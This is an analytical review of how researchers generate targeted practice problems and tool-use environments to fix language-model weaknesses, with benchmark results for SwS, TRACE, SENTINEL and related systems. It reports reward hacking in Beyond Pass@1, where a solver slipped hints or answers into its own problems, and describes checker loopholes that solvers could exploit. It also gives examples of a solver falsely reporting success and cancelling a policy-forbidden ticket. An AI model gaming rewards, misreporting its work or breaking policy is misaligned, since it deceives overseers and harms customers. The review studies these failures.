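The quality filter is the strictest. In the 32B experiment it rejected 78.35% of the problems that reached it, so at most about 217,000 of the million drafts passed. Rejected examples include a house-painting puzzle padded with long hints, a physics question about the photoelectric effect and a triangle problem that asks for both an angle and an area. Nearly 35% of the problems that the solvers attempted were in the right range of difficulty. The 40,000 problems used for training were one in 25 of the original drafts.

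The difficulty filter is mainly meant to remove problems that GRPO would learn nothing from, but it also removes many problems with wrong reference answers. If the correct answer to a problem is 12 but the reference answer is 15, a solver that answers 12 every time scores zero, and SwS drops the problem as too hard. The problem would stay in the training set only if the solver gave the same wrong answer, 15, at least twice in eight attempts.

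Liang and colleagues measured this effect on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems with known answers. The reference answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the solver was the 7B model after its preliminary training. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

| Rule for accepting a reference answer | Problems kept | Correct | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single response | 500 | 80.6% | 97 |
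| The most common response | 500 | 85.4% | 73 |
| The same, if at least half of the responses agree | 444 | 94.4% | about 25 |
| The same, if the solver also gives it at least 25% of the time | 407 | 97.5% | about 10 |

The agreement rule discards 56 problems, about 48 of which had wrong answers. The solver's own attempts are then used to remove another 37, about 15 of which also had wrong answers. This second step also loses about 22 problems that had correct answers but were too hard.

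The 97.5% figure is probably too high for machine-written problems, because some of them may have no answer. People wrote the MATH-500 problems, and each has an answer. The wrong answers that survive are the most harmful kind, because they are mistakes the solver already tends to make, and GRPO will reinforce them. Two models from the same family, as here, may share more of these mistakes than unrelated models would.

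### A geometry problem and its descendants

One of the 7B model's failures was about a triangle ABC with two points, P and Q, on opposite sides of its plane, each equally far from all three corners. Llama extracted concepts such as the properties of equilateral triangles, distances in three-dimensional space, and perpendicular lines and planes. Liang and colleagues show four of the problems that came out of this:

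- Two cones have the same shape, and one is k times as tall as the other. The problem asks for the ratio of their surface areas. The answer is k², and the solver was right every time.
- Two tangents from a point P to a circle of radius r meet at 60°, and each is r√3 long. The problem asks how far P is from the centre. The answer is 2r, and the solver was right half the time.
- A problem about the centres of two circles associated with a triangle has 2 as its reference answer. The solver gave that answer 6.25% of the time.
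- A triangle has sides AB = 7 and AC = 9 with an angle of 60° between them. D is the midpoint of BC, and BD is 3 longer than DC. The problem asks for the length of AD. Its reference answer is 15/2, and the solver never gave it.

The last problem is impossible, as Liang and colleagues point out, because a midpoint divides a side into equal parts. The third is impossible too, though they present it as merely hard. It requires the line between the two centres to be tangent to one of the circles, and a line through a circle's centre can't be tangent to that circle. Both problems had reference answers, so apparently neither the raters nor the answering model had rejected them. The difficulty filter would remove both, along with the cone problem, and keep only the one about tangents.

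That problem is sound but has little to do with the original. The solver failed a problem in three dimensions, and the surviving practice problem needs one right-angled triangle in a plane. SwS targets a topic and a loose set of concepts, so its practice problems can lack the particular difficulty of the failed problem.

### Results

Liang and colleagues add the 40,000 new problems to the original ones and train the solver for another 600 steps on the mixture. For comparison, they train a second copy of each model for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. The table gives averages over eight maths benchmarks, including the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. The published averages use a single run on each AIME contest. The last column shows the gain recalculated with AIME scores averaged over 32 runs, which Liang and colleagues also report.

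| Solver | Original problems only | With SwS problems | Published gain | Gain with averaged AIME scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The 32B figure shrinks mostly because of AIME 2025. On a single run, the score rose 33.3 points, from 6.7% to 40.0%. Averaged over 32 runs, it rose 7.2 points, from 24.6% to 31.8%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the single-run scores represent two and twelve correct answers, and the comparison model scored far below its average on that run. A similar doubt applies to the 7B model's 22.5-point gain on AMC23, which amounts to nine problems out of 40.

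The larger benchmarks give steadier results. The 7B model gained 8.0 points and the 32B model 5.8 on the 675 problems of Olympiad-Bench, and they gained 8.3 and 6.5 points, respectively, on 385 problems from Chinese university entrance exams. SwS very likely improved both models, the 32B model by closer to 4 points than 8.

After SwS training, the 7B model also solved more of the MATH problems it had persistently failed than it did after continued training on the original set: 20% more in intermediate algebra and 5% more in both geometry and precalculus, its three weakest topics. The failed problems stayed in the training mixture, so this is not a held-out test, but SwS training used each of them only about a quarter as often as the comparison run did.

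That comparison model matters because a solver can "recover" a failed problem by luck. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) retested gpt-oss-120b on about 1,250 problems it had failed eight times out of eight. With no further training, it solved 9.5% of them at least once.

### Fresh problems or targeted ones

The main comparison keeps the number of training steps equal but not the number of different problems. One copy of the 7B model trained repeatedly on the same 12,000 problems, while the other had 40,000 it had never seen. New problems may help whatever their topic. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Beyond Pass@1*, that even adding reworded versions of familiar problems kept a solver's answers more varied during training, which left it more to learn from.

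A separate SwS experiment gave two copies of the 7B model the same amount of new material. Liang and colleagues took 40,000 existing problems from Big-Math, a large collection. For one copy, they chose the problems most similar to its 915 failures, divided among topics by failure rate as before. For the other, they chose problems at random. The copy trained on the targeted problems did better, both across all the benchmarks and on the competition-level ones. No language model wrote new problems for either copy, so the advantage must come from the selection.

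It is less certain whether the selection picked out relevant topics or just harder problems. Problems that resemble a solver's failures tend to be harder as well as closer in topic, and the solver quickly mastered the random ones, after which it learned nothing from them. Liang and colleagues' own tests show that difficulty matters by itself. Generated problems that the solver got right five to seven times out of eight gave a fast early improvement that soon stopped, while those it got right one to four times gave the longest-lasting improvement. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) also attributes its gains to the choice of difficulty and not to the size of the dataset, though there the hardest problems added noise to the training of small models. The SwS experiments don't include a random selection matched for difficulty, which would separate the two explanations, or a run of the full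 pipeline on concepts from randomly chosen problems.

Better evidence for targeting comes from outside mathematics. *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) trains small models to operate computer programs, using data generated from a report on each model's weaknesses. Data generated from a report on a different model was less useful. Without a report, generating data over several rounds was no better than generating it all at once.

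### Help from stronger models

Liang and colleagues present SwS as working without distillation, in which a model learns by copying a stronger model's solutions. The solver never sees a worked solution, but a 70-billion-parameter model writes its problems and a specialised reasoning model supplies the answers. Those answers can correct errors that the solver couldn't detect by taking a vote among its own attempts. If it gets a problem right 30% of the time, for example, its most common answer may well be wrong.

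To see how much this help contributes, Liang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct do every step, including writing, rating and answering the problems. Its average score rose by only 1.2 points, from 56.6 to 57.8. Its AIME scores, averaged over 32 runs, fell from 21.6% to 19.8% on the 2024 contest and from 22.3% to 17.8% on the 2025 contest. With those figures in the average, the gain is 0.4 points.

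The 14B model seems to have rated its own problems too leniently. It gave more "perfect" ratings and fewer "bad" ones than the outside raters did in the standard version, and it could already solve nearly half of its problems every time. Liang and colleagues attribute the fall on AIME to the original 17,545 problems, which were already well suited to that contest. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 32B model started from the same problems and improved on AIME with outside help. But the two models differ in size and earlier training, and nobody ran the 14B model with outside help. The experiment suggests that much of the benefit depends on stronger models, but it doesn't show how much.

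Another experiment replaced the answering model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Liang and colleagues call a weak teacher. The 7B solver improved in all seven MATH topics and finished ahead of its teacher in six. This shows that a solver can surpass the model that supplies its answers, which would be hard to explain as copying. Liang and colleagues also take it as a sign that SwS could improve even the best models, for which no stronger teacher exists. The evidence for that is weaker, because before the training the teacher was ahead of the solver in six of the seven topics, behind only in geometry and on AIME 2024, and because Llama still wrote the problems.

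*Beyond Pass@1* uses no outside models. When the solver gets a problem right only occasionally, it takes one of its own correct solutions and writes a new problem to fit it. The new problem should then have the same human-supplied answer as the original. At first the system rewarded the solver for any new problem for which it could reach that answer, and the solver learned to put hints, or the answer itself, into the text. Liang and colleagues stopped this by rewarding only problems that the solver got right some of the time, but not too often.

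They compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are averages over six hard contest benchmarks, with 32 runs on each.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original problems only | 22.5 |
| The same, for longer | 24.6 |
| Extra attempts at weak problems | 21.7 |
| New versions of easier problems | 22.8 |
| New versions of weak problems | 27.9 |

New versions of weak problems beat new versions of easier ones by 5.1 points, with the same model writing both, which supports targeting weak problems. The lead over longer training is less certain, because Liang and colleagues used AIME scores to choose which stage of each training run to report, and the lead is only 0.8 points on the four other benchmarks.

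This experiment also produced a clear case of narrow learning. Every original problem and every new version had a whole-number answer. The solver's score on MATH-500, where answers take many forms, fell to 75.6%, compared with 87.0% for ordinary training on the same originals. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answer raised it to 88.6%.

### What later systems changed

Some systems diagnose failures more precisely. *TTSR* (2026) gives a language model both the problem and the failed attempt. The model identifies the faulty reasoning in one sentence, describes what triggers it, and writes a new problem likely to trigger it again. This could distinguish a dropped minus sign from a misunderstood theorem. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for operations that a model handles worse in combination, such as counting and comparing within one problem,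 then selects suitable examples from an existing pool of synthetic data.

Lu and colleagues changed how the new problems are written. They first showed a strong model a hard problem with its solution and asked for a variation. Training on the variations that passed a difficulty filter worked no better than training on the originals, with an average of 63.9 on four contest benchmarks against 65.3. Many of the variations were shallow, with new numbers or a new story around the same problem. The result shows that writing new problems from hard ones doesn't automatically help, though the experiment didn't use the SwS method, which passes on only concepts.

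Their method, MagicBeanStalk, takes the hard problem apart and builds a new one from similar pieces:

1. A strong model solves the problem and splits it into at most three easier ones, which it may split again.
2. A weaker model that fails the original tries it again with the solved pieces in view. If no such model improves, the strong model has to find a different split.
3. The strong model writes harder variants of the smallest pieces and combines them step by step into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
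4. The solver attempts the result eight times, and the system keeps it if some attempts succeed and some fail.

In the same comparison, this method scored 69.2. In a longer experiment on eight benchmarks, it raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 61.2 to 69.8. Training on existing problems of suitable difficulty reached 67.0, 2.8 points less than training on the new problems.

Part of that improvement comes from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. Lu and colleagues trained and tested it with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer. When they doubled the limit in testing, the untrained model scored 75.9 and the trained one 77.4, a lead of only 1.5 points. The trained model kept a lead of 10.9 points on a harder set of 47 competition problems.

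The same training data raised another model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from 72.4 to 77.9, although nobody had selected the problems for its weaknesses. That test used only one attempt per problem, but it suggests that some of the benefit comes from well-made hard problems in general.

MagicBeanStalk relies on stronger models even more than SwS does. It used five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to solve the hard problems, but errors remained. When Lu and colleagues had three other leading models check 150 of the finished maths problems, all three rejected the reference answer to 8% of them.

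*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose reward had stopped rising after two rounds of reinforcement learning, though it was still weak in particular areas of mathematics. Its developers had larger Qwen models solve new problems in those areas, then trained the small model to imitate the solutions. They chose imitation because they believe that reinforcement learning, at least in their setting, tends only to strengthen what a model can already do.

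## Building a practice environment for each missing skill

A solver can practise maths on questions with known answers, but to practise using tools it also needs something to act on, such as a database of orders and a customer who replies. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the skills a solver lacks and has a language model write a separate practice environment for each one. The Stanford researchers released the paper in April 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference.

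They tested it mainly on τ²-bench, which succeeds τ-bench and belongs to the same benchmark family used to test SENTINEL. Their version has 114 retail and 50 airline tasks. The main solver was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, which passed 54 of the 164 tasks before training.

### Comparing failures with successes

The solver first attempts tasks in the target environment. A second language model reads successful and failed rollouts and proposes skills that might explain the difference. It then gives each rollout one of three labels for each skill: "not needed", "present" or "lacking". From these labels TRACE calculates two error rates, the gap between them, and a measure called coverage:

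error rate in failures = failures lacking the skill / failures that needed it

error rate in successes = successes lacking the skill / successes that needed it

gap = error rate in failures − error rate in successes

coverage = failures lacking the skill / all failures

TRACE builds an environment for a skill only if the gap is at least 20 percentage points and the coverage is at least 10%. The table applies these rules to three invented weaknesses of a solver that failed 120 tasks.

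| Weakness | Lacking in failures that needed it | Lacking in successes that needed it | Gap | Coverage | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads price tables | 45 of 100 | 6 of 60 | 35 points | 37.5% | Yes |
| Never asks for confirmation | 90 of 100 | 54 of 60 | 0 points | 75% | No |
| Miscalculates dates | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 70 points | 6.7% | No |

The second row shows why it helps to look at successes as well as failures. The solver skips the confirmation question as often when it succeeds as when it fails, so the habit can't explain its failures. Someone who read only the failures would see the question missing from three quarters of them and might build an environment to fix that. The third weakness does seem to cause failures, but too few to justify an environment.

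The same comparison misses any weakness that the checker doesn't test for. For example, TRACE will never select the missing confirmations, even though they break the store's policy. The gap may also be too large if the labelling model is given the outcome of each rollout and checks the failed ones more closely for mistakes.

On τ²-bench, TRACE selected four skills. Kang and colleagues give an example of the solver lacking each one:

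- Structured data reasoning. A customer wants an economy flight after 11 am. The solver misreads which price belongs to economy, calculates the wrong total, and the payment repeatedly fails.
- Tool-calling precision. A customer wants a refund to the credit card that paid for the order, but the solver enters the customer's gift card.
- Multi-step task completion. A customer asks to cancel two reservations and change a third. The solver cancels one and says goodbye.
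- Precondition verification. The solver cancels a basic economy ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The booking tool doesn't enforce the policy, so the cancellation goes through.

Over ten runs of the diagnosis, tool-calling precision came up eight times and the other three skills every time. Candidates such as numerical reasoning and ending the conversation too early appeared much less often. These runs may not have been fully independent. The instructions in Scaling Intelligence's *TRACE* code repository, which the researchers' laboratory published for the first version of the system, have the model propose candidate skills once and then label the rollouts ten times. If the published runs followed that procedure, they show that the labelling is consistent, but the model might still list different skills if it proposed candidates again.

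Labels can be consistent and still be wrong. Better evidence comes from the original τ-bench work, for which Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o rollouts by hand. The mistakes they found correspond closely to TRACE's four skills. This suggests that the automatic diagnosis is sensible, but also that a person could have reached much the same list after reading a few dozen rollouts.

### From a skill to an environment

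Next, a coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, writes the environment. Scaling Intelligence names Claude Code and Codex as suitable agents. The agent receives a description of the skill, an account of what the solver does wrong and what it should do, and examples of failed rollouts. The environment it writes has to meet several requirements.

Each task must come from a *seed*, a number that determines every random choice in the program. The same seed always gives the same customer, database and request, so all the attempts in a GRPO group start from the same state. Different seeds must give tasks that differ in more than a few names and numbers.

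The environment keeps the target's rules and tools, with the same tool names, inputs and output formats, but fills the database with new data. A solver that learns to read a flight table during practice will see the same kind of table in the test, with different flights. The instructions tell the agent to train the skill and avoid copying the benchmark's surface details.

The environment should also focus on one skill. To keep the difficulty moderate, the agent aims for tasks on which the untrained solver succeeds about 30% to 60% of the time. Under its instructions, the agent should give partial credit so that rewards differ within a group, and should avoid a simple pass-or-fail reward unless the solver already succeeds about 40% to 60% of the time.

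After writing the program, the agent runs at least 100 practice attempts. The average reward should be between 0.3 and 0.6, with a standard deviation above 0.2, and rewards should vary within more than 60% of groups.

### One environment, step by step

The appendix to the paper includes pseudocode for the structured data environment. Each task goes through five stages:

1. The seed selects the airline or the shop and then a type of task. Types that the solver failed more often come up more often.
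2. The program creates a database. For the shop it contains products with at least ten variants each, stock levels, and a customer with past orders.
3. The program creates a request. It may include a fallback preference, require matching information from different records, or have the customer reveal the details gradually.
4. The solver talks to a language model playing the customer and calls tools that read or change a copy of the database.
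5. When the customer ends the conversation, the checker scores the result.

Suppose the seed produces a customer who wants to exchange a desk lamp and hear the price of the new one. They want the cheapest black lamp in stock or, if every black lamp costs more than $40, the cheapest white one. The database has a black lamp at $46 and white ones at $31 and $38, so the right choice is the white lamp at $31. The program can determine this because it created both the data and the request.

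To score the attempt, the checker applies the correct exchange to a fresh copy of the starting database. It then compares the fingerprint of that database with that of the one the solver left behind. If they match and the solver's messages contain the price, the reward is 1. If they match but the price is missing, the reward is 0.3. If the solver ordered the black lamp, the reward is 0, even if it told the customer that everything had gone well. For requests that don't change the database, the reward is 1 if the required information appears in the messages and 0 otherwise.

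A program that creates the data can calculate the correct result exactly, which removes one weakness of SwS, where a reference answer was only the most common answer from another language model. The calculation still depends on the program being right. For example, if two white lamps both cost $31 and the program recorded only one as correct, the checker would reject a valid exchange for the other.

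### A small adapter for each skill

TRACE doesn't retrain the whole solver on these environments. It uses LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them called an *adapter*. If W is one of the solver's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices, and only these two change during training. Each adapter has about 1.6 billion trainable numbers, or 5.3% of the size of the solver. GRPO trains one adapter per environment for up to 40 rounds.

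To combine the four adapters, TRACE adds a small *gate* to each adapted layer of the network. The gate gives every adapter a weight based on the text the model is processing, and the layer uses the adapter with the largest weight. The choice can change with every token, so the solver might use one adapter while reading a price table and another while filling in a tool call. TRACE trains the gates separately, with the solver and the adapters frozen, and adds a penalty that discourages the gates from always choosing the same adapter.

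In the first version of *TRACE*, the base model read the customer's request and chose one adapter for the entire task. That version passed 77 of the 164 tasks, compared with 79 for the version with gates, so choosing again at every token added little.

### Results in customer service

The table gives the current results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The number of tasks is calculated from the published percentages.

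| Training | Pass rate | Tasks passed, out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 54 |
| GRPO directly on the target environment | 37.8% | 62 |
| Untargeted synthetic environments | 38.4% | 63 |
| Skill descriptions in the prompt, with no training | 39.6% | 65 |
| One skill, one adapter | 40.3% | 66 |
| Four skills, one shared adapter | 40.9% | 67 |
| Four skills, four adapters with gates | 48.2% | 79 |

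The untargeted environments come from Agent World Model, a system that generates environments for tool use in general. The fourth row uses GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. Kang and colleagues used it to refine the descriptions of the skills TRACE identified, in order to raise the solver's pass rate on the target environment.

The full system raised the number of airline tasks passed from 12 to 22 and the number of retail tasks passed from 42 to 57. In this test, the solver made one attempt per task and always chose its most likely next token. In a second test, with some randomness in token choice and three attempts per task, the full system's average pass rate was 46.1%, compared with 32.1% for the base model and 36.4% for direct training. The 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap, but they probably don't reflect how much results would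 vary if the researchers repeated the training.

Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger solver, also improved, though by less. Its score rose from 50.0% to 59.1%, or from 82 tasks to 97, compared with 53.7% after direct training.

### Targeting or combining adapters

The last two rows of the table give the most informative comparison. Both solvers practised in the same four environments, with matched training budgets. The solver with a shared adapter passed 13 more tasks than the base model. Giving each skill its own adapter and adding gates brought another 12, about half of the total improvement.

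With a single adapter, targeted practice has only a small advantage. Training in four targeted environments led to 67 passes, compared with 62 for direct training and 63 for the untargeted environments. The result for one skill is probably slightly inflated, because it comes from the best individual adapter, which was apparently chosen using the same tasks.

Kang and colleagues tried other ways of putting the four skills into one model. Merging the finished adapters mathematically gave 39.6%. Training a new adapter gave 37.8%, whether it imitated successful rollouts from all the environments or imitated the four specialised adapters on its own attempts. None of these matched the gated version, so the four skills seem to interfere with each other when they share an adapter.

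Two further experiments would show how much the diagnosis itself matters. One would split the benchmark's tasks among four adapters, train each directly on its share, and combine them with gates. The other would build environments for four skills that the diagnosis had rejected. Without these experiments, it remains possible that four gated adapters would outperform a single adapter even with less carefully chosen practice.

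Targeted practice also differs from direct training in difficulty. The untrained solver fails two thirds of the benchmark's tasks, and the benchmark gives no partial credit, so direct training probably produces many groups in which every attempt fails. The generated environments avoid this by design. During direct training, the pass rate fell to 35.4% after 3,840 rollouts and ended at 37.8%, while TRACE improved steadily up to 5,120 rollouts. The difference could come from better targeting, more suitable difficulty or the partial credit, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

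The GEPA result is some evidence that the diagnosis is useful in itself. Without changing any weights, adding descriptions of the missing skills to the prompt brought 11 more passes, nearly as many as training the best adapter did. But GEPA tuned those descriptions on the target environment, which may account for part of the gain.

### Whether the test was held out

In the customer service experiment, Kang and colleagues probably evaluated TRACE on the same tasks they used to diagnose the model's failures, although neither the paper nor the instructions from Scaling Intelligence confirm this. They state that diagnosis and training in the coding experiment used a separate collection of tasks, but they don't say this about customer service. They report each skill's share of "failed benchmark tasks", describe the four skills as coming from failed τ²-bench rollouts, and score the solver on all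 164 tasks. Users following the instructions supply the model's "evaluation results" for the diagnosis.

If so, τ²-bench wasn't a held-out test. The solver wouldn't have seen the answers, because the practice databases contain new customers and products. But the coding agent would have seen examples of the solver's failures on the test, and the practice tasks would have followed the test's mix of difficulties. A company that wants a better agent for one shop might be happy with that, but the score would still overstate how well the solver handles new requests, even in the same shop.

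Direct training and GEPA also used the target environment, so they had an advantage similar to TRACE's or larger. Agent World Model's environments had no connection to the benchmark, so TRACE's lead over them is less impressive.

One experiment tests the solver trained for τ²-bench on a different benchmark, ToolSandbox, without further training. ToolSandbox simulates a phone assistant in 129 scenarios and gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1 based on how closely it matches the right milestones.

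| Solver | Average similarity | Perfect scores, out of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.411 | 19 |
| Direct training on τ²-bench | 0.430 | 19 |
| TRACE on τ²-bench | 0.482 | 20 |
| TRACE on ToolSandbox | 0.560 | 26 |

Practice for customer service raised similarity about half as much as practice for ToolSandbox itself. It produced only one more perfect attempt, but it made the solver better at partly completing unfamiliar tasks, which is evidence against purely narrow learning.

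The ToolSandbox environments show how easily practice can become narrow. In one failure, a user asked the solver to turn on the wifi. The request failed because the phone was in low-battery mode, and the solver reported the error and gave up. TRACE named the missing skill "permission error recovery" and generated an environment in which low-battery mode blocks certain tools. A solver could do well there by learning to switch off low-battery mode whenever something fails. Its score on ToolSandbox, which contains the same obstacle, would then improve even if the solver hadn't learned to investigate errors in general. Varying the obstacles, and including some that the solver should not remove, would make that shortcut less useful.

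### Results in software engineering

The coding experiment separates practice from testing more cleanly. The solver practised in three generated environments, and the researchers then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. For each problem, the solver has to change the code so that the code passes tests the solver hasn't seen.

| Training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
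|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 68.0% |
| SWE-RL | 32.6% | 70.4% |
| One skill | 36.6% | 71.0% |
| Three skills, combined | 41.0% | 73.2% |

SWE-RL is a reinforcement learning method for software engineering. The smaller gain, in the second column, still amounts to 26 more problems solved. Separate adapters mattered less here than in customer service. For the weaker solver, one adapter accounts for 53 of the 75 extra problems solved, and combining three adds the other 22. The coding results are therefore better evidence that a single generated environment can teach something useful.

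OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark in February 2026 after an audit, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

These faults affect a model's scores both before and after training, so they distort that comparison less than a comparison between different models. Stanford AI Lab (2026) promoted TRACE by pointing out that the trained Qwen3.6-27B scored higher than much larger models, including GPT-5.2-Codex. But the untrained model already scored 68.0%, and the larger models' scores come from a public leaderboard, so that comparison provides little evidence about the training method.

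### Checking the generated checkers

Every environment that TRACE generates comes with a new checker, and the published procedure tests only the distribution of the checker's rewards. That test would catch an environment in which every attempt scores 0, but not a checker that rewards the wrong thing. For example, a checker that ignored the solver's work and gave 0 or 1 with equal probability would meet all three targets, with an average reward of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5, and different rewards within about 99% of groups of eight attempts.

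The pseudocode for the structured data environment contains a more realistic gap. When a customer only wants information, the checker looks for the required values anywhere in the solver's messages. If the customer asks for the price of the cheapest lamp, a solver could list the price of every lamp and get full marks. In the phone environment, the solver earns 60% of the reward on some tasks for calling the right tool, and the rest depends on matching keywords in its reply. Kang and colleagues don't report whether a person inspected the generated checkers, or how often the checkers accept bad attempts.

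The final scores are an indirect check because they come from the benchmarks' own checkers. If the practice environments had mostly rewarded tricks that work nowhere else, the solver wouldn't have passed 25 more customer-service tasks. But the generated checker for the structured data environment works much like the one in τ²-bench. Both compare databases and check for required information, so τ²-bench would miss some of the same faults, including the skipped confirmation.

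## Generating new tasks while training is under way

TRACE diagnoses a solver once, before training begins, so its practice environments target the same skills throughout. But a solver's weaknesses change as it learns, so some systems check for new failures at regular intervals and add tasks during training. The main example is SENTINEL, which researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere released in June 2026 to train customer-service agents. Two systems from 2024 had already used parts of this approach.

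### WebRL and DataEnvGym

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, trained language models to carry out instructions on five websites, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. They had few training instructions, so after each phase of training, GPT-4o wrote new ones similar to those that the model being trained had failed. A network trained to predict success from the starting page then rated the new instructions, and the researchers kept those rated between 0.05 and 0.75. They also read the instructions and removed any that were clearly impossible. Each phase used 500 new instructions.

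The new instructions had no checkers, so Qi and colleagues trained a language model to judge success from the instruction, the solver's actions and the final page. Its judgements were about 80% accurate. On 165 test tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate was 4.8% before training, 20.6% after imitating human demonstrations, and 42.4% after WebRL. DigiRL, which trains on a fixed set of tasks, reached 30.3%. DigiRL also updates the model differently, so the new tasks may not account for the whole 12-point gap.

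Changing the tasks from phase to phase can make a solver forget what it learned earlier. To prevent this, WebRL mixes some of the solver's past successes into each phase. When Qi and colleagues left them out, performance got worse over time.

*DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model improves more when its training examples are based on its errors. A teacher model, GPT-4o, wrote training examples for a smaller student model over several rounds. In some versions the teacher received a plain list of the student's errors, and in others a list sorted by skill. With the plain list, students gained an average of 4.6 percentage points on tests of visual question answering, mathematics and programming. When the researchers replaced the errors with random examples from the training data, the average gain was 1.1 points.

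The students in that experiment learned by imitating the teacher's answers, without reinforcement learning. The benefit of seeing the errors also varied by subject. On a benchmark for tool use, the subject closest to SENTINEL's, students gained 20.0 points on average with the errors and 16.9 without them.

### From a wrong bottle to a practice task

In SENTINEL, a *controller* looks for patterns in the solver's failures, a *proposer* writes new tasks, and the *solver* trains on them. The solver is Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and its tasks are set in the retail domain of τ²-bench.

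Suppose a customer wants to exchange a 500 ml water bottle for the 1,000 ml version. The solver finds the right order and understands that the customer wants an exchange, but it enters the item number of another 500 ml bottle. The failure leads to new practice in five steps:

1. Collect. In each batch, the solver attempts 16 tasks eight times each. After 12 batches, the controller removes repeated attempts at the same task with identical tool calls, then takes a sample of failures and successes.
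2. Diagnose. A language model reads the sampled failures along with the customers' instructions, the correct actions and a breakdown of each score. Its prompt lists 12 kinds of failure to consider, such as choosing the wrong item, ending the conversation too early and asking for too many confirmations. The model reports which patterns recur, how often, and why.
3. Set priorities. The controller compares the patterns with those from earlier rounds. If the solver has been choosing wrong variants for several rounds, that weakness gets a high priority. If it now passes most tasks of that kind, the priority falls.
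4. Write. The proposer writes a request that turns on a small difference between similar products. For example, the customer might ask for a steel bottle that comes in two sizes and mention the size only once.
5. Train. The new task joins the original ones in the training pool, and the solver trains on the mixture with GRPO. A filter drops groups in which all eight attempts pass or all eight fail.

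The controller thus runs once every 12 × 16 × 8 = 1,536 attempts, and the proposer adds at most ten tasks each time. The solver works on 192 tasks in those 12 batches, counting repeats, so ten new tasks make little difference at first unless training draws on them especially often. *SENTINEL* does not give the size of the original pool or the total number of tasks added, so it is unclear how much of the training used targeted tasks.

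### Why the tool calls come first

When a language model writes a request and its reference answer together, the two can easily fail to match. The customer might ask for a black bottle while the answer contains the item number of a blue one, or of a black one that is out of stock. A solver that handled the request correctly would then score 0. SwS had the same problem with its impossible triangle, which still had a reference answer.

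SENTINEL's main text describes a way around this that builds on an earlier system, Trajectory2Task. The proposer first selects a customer and some of the orders from the database. A language model generates a plausible goal for this customer and makes the tool calls to achieve it, which the shop's software executes. The proposer then writes the customer's request, which must lead to those calls without revealing them. The calls serve as the reference answer.

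Executing the calls proves that the order exists and that the tools accept the item numbers, but not that the store's policy allows the exchange, because tools in these benchmarks don't enforce every rule. A request can also pass this check and still have more than one reasonable interpretation. If the customer asks for "a bigger bottle" and the catalogue has two bigger sizes, a solver can make a sensible choice and still fail. The proposer is instructed to include enough detail to determine the exact actions, but the paper describes no separate test of whether a request does so.

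### New actions or only new wording

The prompt in the paper's appendix describes a narrower procedure. The proposer receives a failed attempt and the correct actions for that task, and must write a new scenario that leads to exactly the same actions. It fills in five fields: the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, how the customer should behave, and any facts the solver must report. The new task uses the same scoring as the failed one.

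A solver would learn different things from the two procedures. If the proposer builds new sequences of calls, a solver that confused two bottles might next have to distinguish two lamps, then two keyboards, with each pair in a different customer's order. To succeed consistently, it has to compare each product's details with the request.

If the proposer rewrites only the request, the customer still ends up with the same 1,000 ml bottle. The solver could learn to read sizes more carefully, but it could also memorize the right item number for this customer. The new request may be easier too, because the prompt recommends wording such as "the 1000ml bottle, not the 500ml one", which points out the difference the solver missed. An easier version can help when the solver always fails the original, and it can fix ambiguous instructions. But it gives less practice in noticing a difference that the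 customer mentions only in passing.

Rewriting may also weaken the guarantee that comes from executing the calls. The required final database stays the same, but the proposer writes the field that lists facts the solver must report, such as a refund amount. If the checker uses that field, a mistake by the proposer could cause the checker to reject correct attempts.

The appendix presents its prompts as the ones SENTINEL used, while the main text says that the proposer constructs a new sequence of calls for each task. The two accounts may describe different stages, but the paper doesn't explain how they fit together. How general a skill the solver learned depends partly on which account better describes what the software did.

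### Results on the retail test

The table gives the percentage of retail tasks that the solver passed. The second column counts only tasks that it passed in both of two attempts, and the third counts only tasks that it passed in all of three attempts.

| Training | One attempt | Both of two | All of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| General synthetic tasks | 69.0 | 55.6 | 47.4 |
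| SENTINEL | 74.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |

SENTINEL leads training on general tasks by 5.9 percentage points for a single attempt and 3.8 points for three. If the test has the same 114 retail tasks that TRACE used, 5.9 points is about seven tasks. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary when training is repeated, so part of the lead could be luck.

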